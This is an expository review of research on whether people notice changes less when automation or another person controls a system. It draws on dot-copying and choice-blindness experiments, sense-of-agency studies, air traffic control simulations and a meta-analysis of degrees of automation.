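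In the second experiment, participants had information about both the current route and the proposed one. Access to the program's reasoning now had little effect on complacency, and individual differences seemed to matter more, probably because people who can compare the routes themselves have less use for the program's reasons. If so, showing the reasons would help most when they give the operator information he or she lacks, and might be useless or even harmful when the screen is already full.

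Whether an operator accepts a wrong route measures judgement, and doesn't directly measure awareness. An operator might know exactly where all three vehicles are and still be persuaded by a bad argument. The experiments also didn't include people steering the convoy by hand for comparison, so they can't show how much of the awareness lost to automation an explanation restores. Testing this would require three groups: people who control a system, people who watch it with an ordinary display, and people who watch it with a display of its actions and plans. If the third group kept track of the system as well as the first, Woods and Sarter's view could account for the whole loss.

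In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) describes another experiment, which is more encouraging but not conclusive. It found benefits of transparency when air traffic controllers' software for resolving conflicts was imperfect. But a brighter indicator could not have helped the pilots who looked at a mode indication without grasping its implications, because they needed to know what the mode would do to the aircraft. Barshi therefore wants training to cover the logic behind the automation as well as its controls. He also wants supervisors to develop what he calls "proper paranoia", a readiness for even very reliable machines to do something unexpected at any moment.

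## Whether people notice their own changes more or less

People who control a system usually also make the decisions, know the inputs, watch the displays and know which mode they have selected. Each explanation so far depends on having or lacking one of these advantages. None of them shows whether people would notice a change more readily because they had caused it, if they had the same information and paid the same attention either way. Research on perception gives some reason to expect that they would notice it less readily, because people often feel the effects of their own movements less strongly than the same sensations produced by something else.

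### Copying dots from memory

Berberian and Cleeremans (2009), in *Endogenous versus exogenous change*, compared the two kinds of change directly. Forty-five students in Brussels each looked at a pattern of 12 dots for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory by dragging dots into an empty circle with a mouse. They did this 20 times. The experimenters told everyone that the pattern would stay the same, but this was true for only a third of the students.

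For another third of the students, each reproduction became the next pattern to copy. A student who placed a dot slightly too far to the left would see it there on the next trial and copy it with a new error, so students changed the pattern themselves without intending to. For the remaining students, the experimenters altered the pattern between trials, by about 0.61 cm on average in a circle 28 cm wide, to match the changes that students had made through their own errors.

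After the last trial, the experimenters asked the students whether they had noticed anything unusual or changed. Three of the 15 students with self-made changes had noticed, and two of the 15 with externally made changes had. Nobody in the group whose pattern stayed the same reported a change. Groups this small could reveal only a very large difference, and the reports support neither the rule of 2000 nor its opposite.

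The students then looked at five patterns and picked out any they had seen. All 15 whose own errors had gradually turned the original into a different pattern picked only the pattern from trial 11, though the original from trial 1 was also there. Their average confidence was 2.92 out of 3, and most of them believed they had been copying the same pattern all along.

Berberian and Cleeremans nevertheless conclude that people are less sensitive to changes they make themselves. They base this on an indirect measure, the distance between each reproduction and the same student's previous one. The table shows the averages after performance had settled and includes a second experiment with 15 more students.

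| What the student copied | Distance between successive reproductions | Students who reported a change |
|---|---|---|
| The same pattern every time | 0.73 cm | 0 of 15 |
| Their own previous reproduction | 0.63 cm | 3 of 15 |
| A pattern that the experimenters altered | 1.08 cm | 2 of 15 |
| Their own reproduction from two trials earlier | 0.74 cm | 3 of 15 |

They treat an increase in this distance as a sign that a person has registered a change, even without being aware of it. By this measure, students registered the experimenters' changes but not their own.

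The high figure for externally made changes may have a simpler cause. When students copy their own previous reproduction, two successive reproductions differ by one copying error, so a typical error was about 0.63 cm. When the experimenters alter the pattern, successive reproductions differ by the alteration plus two copying errors, one in each reproduction. If these are independent, the expected distance is roughly

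√(0.61² + 0.63² + 0.63²) ≈ 1.08 cm

This matches the observed figure, and it assumes only that students copied whatever was in front of them. The calculation is crude, giving 0.89 cm for an unchanging pattern when the students' reproductions differed by only 0.73 cm. But it means the 1.08 cm isn't good evidence that students sensed a change.

Berberian and Cleeremans ran the second experiment to address a related objection. A student who sees their own last reproduction again has less to compare than one who sees a new pattern, because the new pattern differs from both the previous pattern and what the student has just drawn. The second experiment added a delay of one trial, so self-made changes also differed from both. The distance rose only to 0.74 cm, far below the figure for externally made changes. Copying errors alone can't easily explain this, because they should have made the two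 alternating patterns increasingly different. But students who relied partly on their memory of earlier trials could have kept the patterns similar.

### Why predicted effects may feel weaker

Berberian and Cleeremans explain their result partly through forward models, the brain's predictions of an action's effects. Sensations that match the prediction seem weaker. This effect, called attenuation, is often used to explain why people can't tickle themselves.

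In a 1999 experiment by Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, people moved their left hand and a robot reproduced the movement as a touch on their right palm. The touch felt more ticklish when the robot delayed it by 100 to 300 milliseconds or rotated its direction by 30 to 90 degrees, and the sensation grew stronger as the delay or rotation increased.

Attenuation helps people notice changes they didn't cause. Every eye movement shifts the whole image on the retina, and someone who noticed each shift would find it hard to spot a moving car.

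This account is compatible with the view that controllers detect failures by comparing what happens with what they expected. The same forward model can make people less sensitive to the normal effects of their actions and more sensitive to a fault. So attenuation is no reason to think a pilot flying by hand will miss a failure that makes the aircraft respond abnormally.

Attenuation is a less certain explanation for the dot experiment. Delaying a touch by a fraction of a second was enough to make it more ticklish, but the students saw their misplaced dots again only after finishing the pattern, or a full trial later in the second experiment. A prediction about the immediate effects of a hand movement seems unlikely to last that long. Berberian and Cleeremans suggest that inference, which needs no such prediction, also plays a role. Students who see roughly what they meant to draw may conclude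 that nothing has changed.

### Following a square that one moves oneself

In another experiment, people perceived an object better when they were moving it. Salomon, Szpiro-Grinberg and Lamy (2011), in *Self-Motion Holds a Special Status in Visual Processing*, had students search among four or six moving squares for one with a gap on a particular side. The students reported that square's colour with their left hand, choosing between a light red and a light green that were hard to tell apart, while they kept a computer mouse moving with their right hand.

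The mouse controlled one square, which was no more likely than the others to be the target. The other squares followed recordings of different people's mouse movements. Salomon and colleagues told the 13 students not to look for the square they controlled, and excluded the two who admitted doing so.

The remaining 11 students named the colour correctly on 80.4% of trials when they happened to control the target and on 71.3% when they did not. Guessing would give 50%. Going from four squares to six lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points when they did not control the target, but by only 1.8 points when they did, and that smaller drop could easily have been chance.

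The students might have moved their own square in a distinctive way that made it easier to see. To check this, Salomon and colleagues ran an unusually fair yoked comparison, in which 11 other students saw the same displays and also moved a mouse, but did not control anything with it. These students did no better when the target was a square that an earlier student had controlled.

Control seems to have helped people follow the target more than find it. The students ran out of time on only about 3% of trials, so they usually found the target, but they may have lost it when other squares crossed its path. Knowing how their hand was moving could have helped them keep track of the target. Salomon and colleagues found no evidence that the controlled square attracted attention.

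The experiment doesn't show that people are better at noticing changes they make themselves, because it measured how accurately the students judged a target they were already looking for, and neither the colour nor the gap changed during a trial. Someone who can follow a red square through a crowd might still not notice if it unexpectedly turned green.

A student poster, Sohail's *When do actively controlled visual events guide our attention?*, comes closer to testing this. Twelve people searched 20 coloured ellipses for the one whose orientation was changing in a particular way. They found it faster when they triggered the change themselves with a games controller than when the computer did. This evidence is weak because the sample is tiny, the poster has not been peer reviewed, and people who pressed the button knew exactly when to look for a change.

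### Intended changes and side effects

These results are compatible if people's awareness of a change depends on whether they intended it. Suppose an operator closes a valve, which also raises the pressure in another pipe. She knows about the valve without having to notice it, because she meant to close it. She also caused the rise in pressure, but she may miss it if she wasn't expecting it. If a pump then fails for an unrelated reason, she has to find out from a gauge, an alarm or a colleague.

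Like the rise in pressure, the copying errors in the dot experiment were unintentional, and most of the students didn't notice them. The movements in the square experiment were deliberate, so the students had information about them that they could use to follow the target. They used it without knowing which square they controlled, so people can have this advantage without being aware that they caused anything.

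However, the operator in the valve example knows for certain only that she meant to close the valve. If it sticks halfway, she may still believe it is closed. Drawing experiments show how easily people can assume that an action had the effect they intended. In a classic experiment described by Salomon and colleagues, Nielsen asked people to draw a straight line and used a mirror to make it appear to veer off at an angle. People moved their hidden hand the other way to compensate, without realising it.

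In the four experiments reported in *Deceiving oneself about being in control* (2004), Knoblich and Kircher changed how fast a drawn line moved relative to the hand. Participants often compensated without noticing, much as some pilots seem to have corrected for ice in the simulator. Participants noticed a mismatch more often when it was larger relative to their initial drawing speed. They also noticed more often when the shape of the drawing was wrong, which gave them a cue other than speed.

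People in these experiments did not notice that the experimenter had altered the link between their hand and the line, or that they had altered their own hand movements in response. Their own change is hard to classify as intended or unintended, because they intended to keep the line straight and moved their hand as needed to do so. People making skilled movements may know their goal without knowing what they are doing to reach it.

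If noticing a change depends on intention, people should know about changes they meant to make, provided their actions work, but should have no particular advantage in noticing unintended side effects. The dot experiment gives limited support for this, since students reported self-made and externally made changes about equally often. If attenuation also applied to side effects, people should notice them less often than changes made by others, but the students' reports showed no such difference.

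The rule of 2000 is therefore safest when applied to intended changes compared with changes made by another agent. An operator who deliberately closes a valve already knows about the change, but she has to find out about it if a computer closes the valve. This is an advantage of manual control, though a clear announcement from the computer could remove much of it. The rule would also have to hold for unintended changes before it could count as evidence that making a change helps people notice it, and the one direct comparison does not support that.

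Unintended changes can be the dangerous ones, as they were for the crew near Cali and the pilot who accidentally cancelled the levelling off.

A fairer test could use the valve example. Some people would operate the valves, while others watched a replay and heard beforehand which valve would close and when. On some trials, closing a valve would also raise the pressure in another pipe. Both groups would press the same button when they noticed a rise. If both groups noticed the rises equally often, with similar false-alarm rates, causing a rise would not seem to affect how well people notice it.

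### Changes that people notice but do not report

The dot experiment depends on students' answers to the experimenters' questions, but people don't always mention what they have noticed. Experiments on choice blindness show how much this can matter. People choose one of two pictures, and the experimenter then shows them the other one as if they had chosen it. Many explain why they preferred a picture they had rejected. In the original study of faces, by Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people reported the swap on only 13% of trials.

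People seemed to accept the wrong outcome moments after making their choice. Taken at face value, this is a problem for the idea that people know the intended results of their own actions. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many had noticed the swap and kept quiet. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer 30 times, swapped the chosen picture on eight of those trials, and recorded their pupil size, since pupils widen with surprise.

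People reported 185 of the 328 swaps immediately, or 56%. Afterwards, the experimenters told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. People identified 277 swaps, or 84%, including 115 of the 138 they had given no sign of noticing at the time. They rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped.

Nine of the ten people who never reported a swap said they thought the swaps were part of the experiment. People who reported only some swaps often said they didn't report the others because they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

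Someone could recognise a swap on the sheet without having noticed it earlier. But 30 of the 41 people mentioned the changes before anyone explained them, and their pupils had widened during swaps whether or not they said anything. Wider pupils alone don't prove awareness, since they might also be an unconscious reaction. Combined with people's own accounts, though, they are strong evidence that many had noticed swaps without saying so.

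The case is weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white portraits. They reported 60% of the swaps immediately. Afterwards, they could identify only 43% of all the swaps, including 20 of the 68 they had not reported. The later test probably missed some swaps that people had noticed, because they failed to identify nearly half of those they had reported aloud. Their pupils widened even for swaps they neither reported nor identified. They may have reacted unconsciously, or noticed these swaps and then forgotten them.

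People may therefore notice changes that they don't report. In the dot experiment, the students were confident that they had seen a single pattern, which suggests that most had missed the changes. But in other comparisons of self-made and external changes, people may be more reluctant to report one kind than the other. Someone who suspects that a change is their own mistake may keep quiet about it, like the people who thought they had pressed the wrong key. Self-made changes would then seem harder to notice than they are. Experimenters can reduce this problem by asking about every trial, including those without a change, and by using d′ to separate detection from readiness to report.

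### Feeling less in control

Automation also affects the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who causes an event. Studies of this feeling usually don't test what people notice, so most of them can't show whether people who feel less responsible for what a system does also notice less of it.

The feeling is hard to measure. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* points out that asking "Did you do that?" can seem bizarre when nobody else could have done it. Researchers therefore also use indirect measures, such as temporal binding, the tendency to judge the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than the same interval after an involuntary movement. Many researchers interpret a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

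Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both kinds of measure in a flight simulation. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised an aircraft that had to turn to avoid other traffic. They worked at four levels of automation:

- The person chose a new heading, set it and pressed a button to carry it out.
- The computer chose the heading, and the person set it and pressed the button.
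- The computer chose and set the heading, and the person only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything, and the person watched.

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had worked. People rated their part in causing the manoeuvre lower with each increase in automation. They also judged the interval before the message to be longer as automation increased. This increase was clear for delays of 1.5 and 2.25 seconds, but not for 0.75 seconds.

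At every level, the computer detected the conflict and circled the other aircraft in red, so the experiment couldn't show whether people with less control would have been slower to notice the conflict themselves. The lower ratings may mean only that people accurately reported how little they had done. Someone can closely follow a turn made by the computer and still be right to say that they didn't cause it.

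People can also feel less in control when their actions are just as effective as before. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, asked people to stop a growing circle on a screen before it turned red. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red. They sometimes worked alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a computer program that could also stop the circle. Of the trials with Bobby, the analysis included only those in which the person stopped the circle.

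In the first experiment, with 123 people in the analysis, average ratings of control fell from 68.7 out of 100 when people worked alone to 63.5 when their partner, Bobby, could also act. In the second, with 102 people, they fell from 71.6 to 62.0. When Bobby only watched, the average was 69.7, which was not reliably different from the average when people worked alone. The possibility of Bobby acting seems to have lowered people's ratings, even though they had stopped the circle themselves.

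Temporal binding changed in the opposite direction from people's ratings of control. People held down a key to reproduce the interval between a tone and the circle's change of colour. In the first experiment, their estimates averaged 98% of the true interval when they worked alone and 91% with Bobby. In the second, they averaged 89% and 84%. If shorter estimates indicate a stronger sense of agency, Bobby's presence strengthened it even though it lowered the ratings. The evidence for the change in binding is fairly weak, and Le and colleagues acknowledge a debate over whether binding measures agency or only a perceived causal link.

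Earlier research adds to the doubts about the measure. *The Experience of Agency in Human-Computer Interactions* reports that Obhi and Hall found binding when people worked with a human partner but none when they worked with a computer, even when they knew they had caused the effect themselves. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* cites research in which binding, measured by interval estimates, did not correlate significantly with the other common indirect measure, sensory attenuation, which is how much less strongly people feel the effects of their own actions.

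A person's feeling of control also does not always match how well they notice changes. Salomon and colleagues' students were mostly unsure which square they controlled, yet they identified its colour better. Nielsen's participants thought they were drawing normally and missed a large change in the link between their hand and the line. To find out whether a weaker sense of agency goes with poorer detection, experimenters would have to add unannounced changes to a task like the flight simulation and measure how often people notice them at each level of automation.

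## Whether another person has the same effect as a machine

None of the four works behind the rule of 2000 tested its claim about human agents. Most of the evidence on that claim comes from air traffic control. In the 1990s, US aviation planners proposed Free Flight, under which pilots would choose their own routes and eventually keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would watch and step in only if two aircraft were about to get too close.

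The National Research Council panel expected pilots and automation to affect controllers similarly, and wrote of a loss of "authority and information". An experiment that takes both away from controllers can't show which loss matters.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) compared directing traffic with passively monitoring it, in a simulation with 18 air traffic controllers and moderate or heavy traffic. They measured how accurately and how early the controllers detected conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. They also measured workload, the handling of aircraft entering and leaving the sector, and memory for aircraft positions. Controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they monitored traffic and when it was heavy. The abstract gives no result for memory.

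Metzger and Parasuraman recommended that controllers keep the authority to separate aircraft. Their result supports the claim that people lose track of a system when another person controls it, because pilots, not software, had taken over the job of separating aircraft. But it concerns the detection of danger, and doesn't compare a turn the controller ordered with the same turn a pilot chose to make.

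### Watching traffic that someone else directed

In *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, Willems and Truitt (1999) had 16 experienced controllers from 12 US centres each work four half-hour simulations. The controllers directed traffic as usual in two of the simulations and watched aircraft cross the sector without directing them in the other two. One aircraft entered about every two minutes in light traffic and every minute in heavy traffic.

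In the monitoring runs, the controllers watched a recording of traffic that an experienced colleague had directed. The runs represented a future in which pilots manoeuvre freely, so a human controlled the changes in both the recording and the scenario it represented.

About every five minutes, Willems and Truitt called the controller on the telephone line between sectors and asked a question, leaving the radar display on. Half the questions were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and half were about the future, such as which of two aircraft would reach a certain point first. They counted a quick answer as good awareness. This method depends less on memory than a freeze probe does, because a controller who knows where to look can find the answer on the screen.

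According to the abstract, awareness was lower when controllers monitored, and fell further as traffic increased. The detailed results show a narrower effect. Controllers took about twice as long to answer questions about the present when they monitored heavy traffic as in any of the other three conditions. Monitoring did not slow them significantly in light traffic. Neither monitoring nor traffic level significantly affected how quickly they answered questions about the future.

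This is almost the reverse of what Endsley and Kiris found in their navigation experiment, where people still knew the basic data but understood them less well. Comparing two altitudes on a screen is almost entirely perception, while predicting which aircraft will arrive first requires projection. If controllers lose awareness because they stop evaluating what they see, we would expect them to have more trouble with questions about the future.

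Inattention doesn't easily explain the result either. Willems and Truitt tracked the controllers' eyes and found that they looked at aircraft symbols and labels about as often while monitoring heavy traffic (an average of about 1,810 fixations) as while directing it (about 1,790). The controllers may have taken in less at each glance, as some pilots did when they looked at a mode indicator without understanding what it meant.

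Willems and Truitt also tested memory by removing the aircraft labels from the display at the end of each run and asking the controllers to put them back. At both traffic levels, controllers placed more labels correctly after directing traffic than after monitoring it. Willems and Truitt take this as a sign that directing traffic makes people process it more deeply. But a controller who directs a flight also says its callsign over the radio several times, and repetition alone helps memory. In 1988, Means and colleagues found that controllers recalled twice as much about flights they had controlled a great deal as about flights they had controlled little, which fits both explanations.

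### Feeling as aware as before

After each run, the controllers in Willems and Truitt's experiment rated their overall awareness and their awareness of where aircraft were, where aircraft would be, and potential violations of the separation rules. None of the four ratings differed significantly between directing and monitoring, although they did differ in heavy traffic when tested together. The controllers who took twice as long to answer questions about the present were largely unaware that anything had changed.

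The controllers rated their own awareness lower in heavy traffic, even though, when they were directing the traffic, they answered questions about the present just as quickly as in light traffic. The lower ratings had some basis, because the controllers also recalled a smaller share of the aircraft when traffic was heavy. Still, they seem to have judged their awareness partly by how much was going on, which is a poor guide when a job has just become easier.

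An earlier experiment for the FAA found a similar gap in ratings of performance. In *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997) asked ten controllers from Jacksonville, Florida, to rate how well they had controlled traffic under the rules of the time and under several versions of free flight. The controllers' self-ratings did not differ significantly across these conditions, but supervisors who watched them rated their performance lower when pilots could change course without permission.

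The supervisors knew which rules were in force and may have expected free flight to go badly, so their ratings can't be taken as the truth. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (r = 0.08), and neither was reliably related to the number of conflicts.

These gaps matter because organisations often rely on what operators tell them. Suppose a control centre tries a new system for a month and then asks its staff how it went. If they resemble Willems and Truitt's controllers, they will honestly report that the work is easier and that they know what is going on as well as ever. A manager who approves the system based on these reports may discover the loss of awareness only when someone has to intervene.

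Operators also rely on this judgement. A controller can ask a colleague for help or refuse more aircraft if she realises that she has lost track of the traffic, but she has no reason to do either if she feels fully aware of it.

The ratings and the telephone questions may measure different things. A controller who needs a few more seconds to find an altitude may reasonably feel in touch with the traffic, and the delay often won't matter. But researchers can't tell from the ratings when it will matter, so a trial of a new system needs a measure that doesn't depend on how aware people feel.

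### What else the monitors had lost

In these experiments, controllers who handed over control usually also lost information. In Willems and Truitt's experiment, the controllers who were monitoring did not talk to pilots, so they heard no clearances, which are the instructions that tell a pilot where to fly and how high.

Here is an invented example of why this matters. One aircraft is flying level at 33,000 feet. Another is climbing through 29,000 feet at 2,000 feet per minute, and their paths will cross in two minutes. If the second aircraft keeps climbing, the two will meet at 33,000 feet. But if it is cleared only to 31,000 feet, it will pass 2,000 feet below the first, which was enough separation under the rules of the time.

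The controller who issued the clearance knows the climb will stop before there is a conflict. A monitor who hasn't heard the clearance sees two aircraft apparently on a collision course and has to keep checking until the climb stops. Checking one such pair is easy, but checking ten takes up much of the monitor's time. This might be why monitoring slowed Willems and Truitt's controllers only in heavy traffic. Their monitors did have some information, however, because the aircraft labels updated automatically.

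The monitors also had less reason to make their own plan because, as Willems and Truitt point out, they knew the pilots would follow it only by chance. All of this would happen in the same way whether a person or a machine was directing the aircraft.

Endsley and colleagues' experiment comes closer to separating these losses, because it introduced free flight in steps. Each controller worked two runs under each of four sets of rules, and traffic was about the same in every run. Storms and turbulence gave pilots reasons to deviate from their flight plans between 13 and 18 times per run. Endsley and colleagues froze the simulation four times in each run and asked the controllers about the traffic.

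| Rules | Who decides on deviations | What controllers knew significantly less about than under present rules |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | The controller | (comparison) |
| Direct routes | The controller | Positions of aircraft under their control, callsigns, next sector, effects of weather |
| Direct routes, pilots announce deviations | The pilot, unless the controller objects | Positions of all aircraft, next sector |
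| Direct routes, pilots give no notice | The pilot, unless the controller objects | Positions of all aircraft, callsigns, next sector, effects of weather |

The most important condition is in the second row, where controllers still approved or refused every deviation. The only difference was that aircraft flew straight to their destinations instead of following the usual airways. Yet the controllers knew less about four aspects of the traffic, the same number as when pilots could do what they liked without telling them.

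Direct routes alone reduced awareness, which suggests that awareness doesn't depend mainly on who controls the changes. Endsley and colleagues think the loss came mostly from less predictable traffic. Under present rules, a controller who sees an aircraft on a particular airway can guess where it is going. Without airways, the controller has to work this out for each aircraft. *Visual Search in Complex Displays* (Remington, Johnston and colleagues, 2000) also describes irregular traffic as a possible threat to controllers' awareness.

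Endsley and colleagues also suggest that passive processing contributed, as in the work on automation. It may have, but their results give little sign of it. The controllers' awareness did not keep falling as pilots gained authority, and they reported a higher workload under free flight, whereas Willems and Truitt's monitors reported a lower one. Workload probably rose because Endsley and colleagues' controllers still had to approve or overrule the pilots' decisions, and so had to keep working out what the pilots were doing.

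Whether pilots gave notice may have affected safety more than awareness. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow 13 times in 80 runs, seven of them in the 20 runs where pilots gave no notice. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Some controllers made up for the lack of notice by asking pilots what they intended to do as soon as the aircraft entered the sector.

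The awareness results also need some caution, because the statistics seem to count each freeze as a separate observation, although only ten people took part and answers from the same person tend to resemble one another. Counting them separately makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. Willems and Truitt seem to have analysed the answers to their telephone questions similarly.

### When software takes over part of the job

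In free flight, other people control the aircraft, while in the systems that NASA and researchers at Delft have studied, software takes over part of the controller's work.

In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues had eight retired controllers resolve conflicts in hour-long simulations. In one condition, the controllers also had to find the conflicts. In the other, software found them. The radar display hid all the traffic until the software found a conflict, so that the controllers could play no part in detection. It then showed every aircraft, with the two in conflict highlighted.

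Controllers answered yes-or-no questions about the traffic during each run. The simulations used either present-day traffic or 20% more.

| Measure | Controller detects and resolves | Software detects, controller resolves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, present-day traffic | 77.75% | 74.5% |
| Correct answers, 20% more traffic | 74.25% | 70.25% |
| Average time to a correct answer | 6.1 seconds | 7.1 seconds |
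| Workload on a scale of 1 to 6, present-day traffic | 2.48 | 1.69 |
| Workload on a scale of 1 to 6, 20% more traffic | 3.12 | 2.11 |

The difference in correct answers was not statistically significant. The controllers were about a second slower without the detection task. That difference was statistically significant, but Mercer and colleagues doubt that it matters much in practice.

The loss was much smaller than one might expect from people who spent part of the hour looking at an empty screen. But guessing would give 50% on yes-or-no questions, so scores in the seventies leave limited room for a difference to show, and eight people are too few to rule out a moderate one. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) cites other research in which controllers did lose awareness when they no longer had to detect conflicts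 but still had to resolve them.

The NASA controllers also tended to resolve conflicts sooner when the software had found them, taking an average of 45 seconds rather than 68 (p = 0.088). This comparison isn't quite fair, because timing started when the software detected the conflict in one condition and when the controller reported it in the other. The display also went dark again once a conflict was resolved, which may have encouraged quick, crude solutions such as a change of altitude.

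The controllers issued every instruction in both conditions, so the experiment tests whether searching for conflicts keeps people aware. It provides little evidence about how changes made by another agent affect awareness.

Work at Delft University of Technology is more directly relevant to the rule because it considers software that itself directs aircraft. Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude flights over the Benelux countries and part of Germany, is interested in giving some flights entirely to a computer while controllers direct the rest. De Rooij and colleagues analysed how this would affect the way controllers find and resolve conflicts. They are most concerned about mixed conflicts, in which a person directs one aircraft and the computer directs the other.

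In an earlier simulation by the same group, six controllers could hand over individual flights to a computer and take them back. They seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had handed over. De Rooij and colleagues suspect that the controllers stopped including these flights in their mental picture of the traffic, which would make it harder to spot conflicts between a flight the computer controlled and one they controlled themselves.

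This is an impression, and de Rooij and colleagues give no figures for it. Since the controllers chose which flights to hand over, they may have picked the ones that needed little attention. Controllers already look less at flights that pose no problem, even when nobody else is directing them. The experimenters would have to choose the flights at random to find out whether handing over a flight makes people lose track of it.

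### A person and a machine in the same experiment

None of these experiments compares control by another person with control by a machine under the same conditions. In Metzger and Parasuraman's simulation and both FAA experiments, other people took over from the controller, while NASA and Delft studied software. *Effect of Active and Passive Control on Air Traffic Controller Dynamic Memory* (Rantanen, 1993) tested controllers' memory under manual control and in highly automated traffic, but not while another person directed the aircraft.

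Another FAA simulation came closer to testing this, because it varied both the amount of automation and the controller's role. Awareness was lower with more automation, and lower for the data controller, who assists, than for the radar controller, who directs the traffic. The rule predicts both results, but the data controller also has other duties and spends more time on other displays, so the two roles differ in more than who directs the aircraft.

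Comparing separate experiments doesn't solve the problem. Watchers were slower than controllers to notice a failure both in Young's tracking study, where they watched another person, and in Wickens and Kessel's, where they watched an autopilot. But the person in Young's study adapted to the failure, which hid it from the watcher, while the autopilot did not adapt. A colleague may therefore be harder to supervise than a machine because of this adaptation rather than because the colleague is human, since an autopilot that adapted equally well would hide the failure too.

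A person in control can also tell an observer what they are doing. The controllers in Endsley and colleagues' study could ask a pilot why an aircraft was turning and get an answer. Some machines can't explain their actions this way, though a designer can add the ability. If people keep better track of a talkative colleague than of a silent autopilot, the talking may be the reason.

The two pilots of an airliner would make a better comparison than a driver and a passenger, because a passenger has no duty to watch the road and may miss a hazard just from looking out of the side window. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and both have the same instruments, hear the same radio calls and know the flight plan. However, the pilot monitoring may not feel the forces on the controls.

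Experimenters could also use the same cockpit to run the missing test. They could record a flight with several unannounced changes and replay it to pilots in a simulator, with the controls moving as they did originally. They would tell half the pilots that a colleague was flying and the other half that the autopilot was. The briefing would otherwise be the same, and all the pilots would press the same button when they noticed a change. If the two groups did equally well, a difference found in real cockpits would have to come from how colleagues and autopilots behave. If they did not, pilots' beliefs about who or what was flying would themselves affect performance, perhaps because pilots check a trusted machine less often than a colleague, or hesitate to report a colleague's mistake.

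## Whether awareness falls steadily as automation rises in real work

Designers usually choose how much of a task to automate, not whether to automate all or none of it. An air traffic control centre might buy software that highlights conflicts, also proposes solutions, or carries the solutions out. If operators' awareness fell by a predictable amount with each increase in automation, a manager could weigh that loss against the benefits before buying. An influential hypothesis predicts this pattern, but most of the evidence for it comes from students doing simplified tasks.

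### The trade-off hypothesis

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues set out the lumberjack hypothesis, which they named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. As a machine takes over more of a task, performance should improve and workload should fall, as long as the machine works. When it fails, people who had more automation should do worse because they have lost more awareness.

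One example is a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. A highly automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate than a less automated one. But if both versions gave a wrong position, surgeons using the highly automated one should have more trouble.

To test the hypothesis, researchers need to compare how automated two systems are. They combine the levels and stages of automation into a single "degree of automation", which rises when a machine does more within a stage or also takes over a later one. For example, a hospital program that diagnoses a patient and recommends a treatment has a higher degree of automation than one that only diagnoses.

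This method can't rank every pair of systems. One program might make the whole diagnosis and leave the treatment to the doctor, while another only offers hints about both. The first does more at the earlier stage, but only the second helps with the later one, so neither is clearly more automated.

In a stronger version of the hypothesis, the drawbacks grow most sharply when the machine starts choosing the action as well as analysing the information. This agrees with Endsley's view that making decisions keeps people aware.

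### Pooling eighteen experiments

Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the hypothesis in a 2014 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They found 18 experiments since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used ranks instead.

The following invented experiment shows how the method works. Suppose that only the last condition differs significantly from the others:

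| Condition | Degree of automation | Correct answers about the situation | Awareness rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person works by hand | 0 | 80% | 3 |
| Computer highlights problems | 1 | 78% | 3 |
| Computer recommends an action | 2 | 74% | 3 |
| Computer acts | 3 | 60% | 1 |

The three conditions that don't differ significantly share ranks 2, 3 and 4, so each gets the average, 3. Kendall's tau (τ) then measures how well the two orderings agree, from −1 for complete disagreement to +1 for complete agreement. It compares the conditions in pairs:

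τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / √(pairs untied on automation × pairs untied on awareness)

There are six pairs of conditions. In the three that include the last condition, more automation goes with less awareness. The other three are tied on awareness, so τ = (0 − 3)/√(6 × 3), or about −0.71.

Tau would be the same if people in the last condition had answered only 20% correctly. It therefore measures how consistently awareness falls, not how far. With only two conditions, tau can only be −1, 0 or +1, and in a small experiment without significant differences it is 0 even if average awareness drops steeply.

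The meta-analysis averaged these values across experiments. The intervals below follow from its published averages and test statistics.

| Relation of more automation to | Experiments | Average τ | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | +0.24 to +0.78 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | −0.69 to +0.02 |
| Performance on other tasks while it works | 8 | +0.29 | −0.05 to +0.63 |
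| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | −0.66 to +0.17 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | −0.66 to +0.07 |

Only the benefit for routine performance is well established. The results for awareness and for performance after a failure point in the predicted direction, but the meta-analysis used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect in only one direction and so reach significance more easily. Even so, the awareness result only just reached significance. The published test statistic for workload (t = −1.28 across 12 experiments) corresponds to a p of about 0.11, not the stated 0.056, so that result is weaker than reported.

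The average for awareness also combines conflicting results. As automation increased, awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four. The score was −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment and +0.60 in Endsley and Kaber's game with moving boxes. An average of such varied results can't show that awareness falls steadily, or that a designer should expect it to fall in a particular system.

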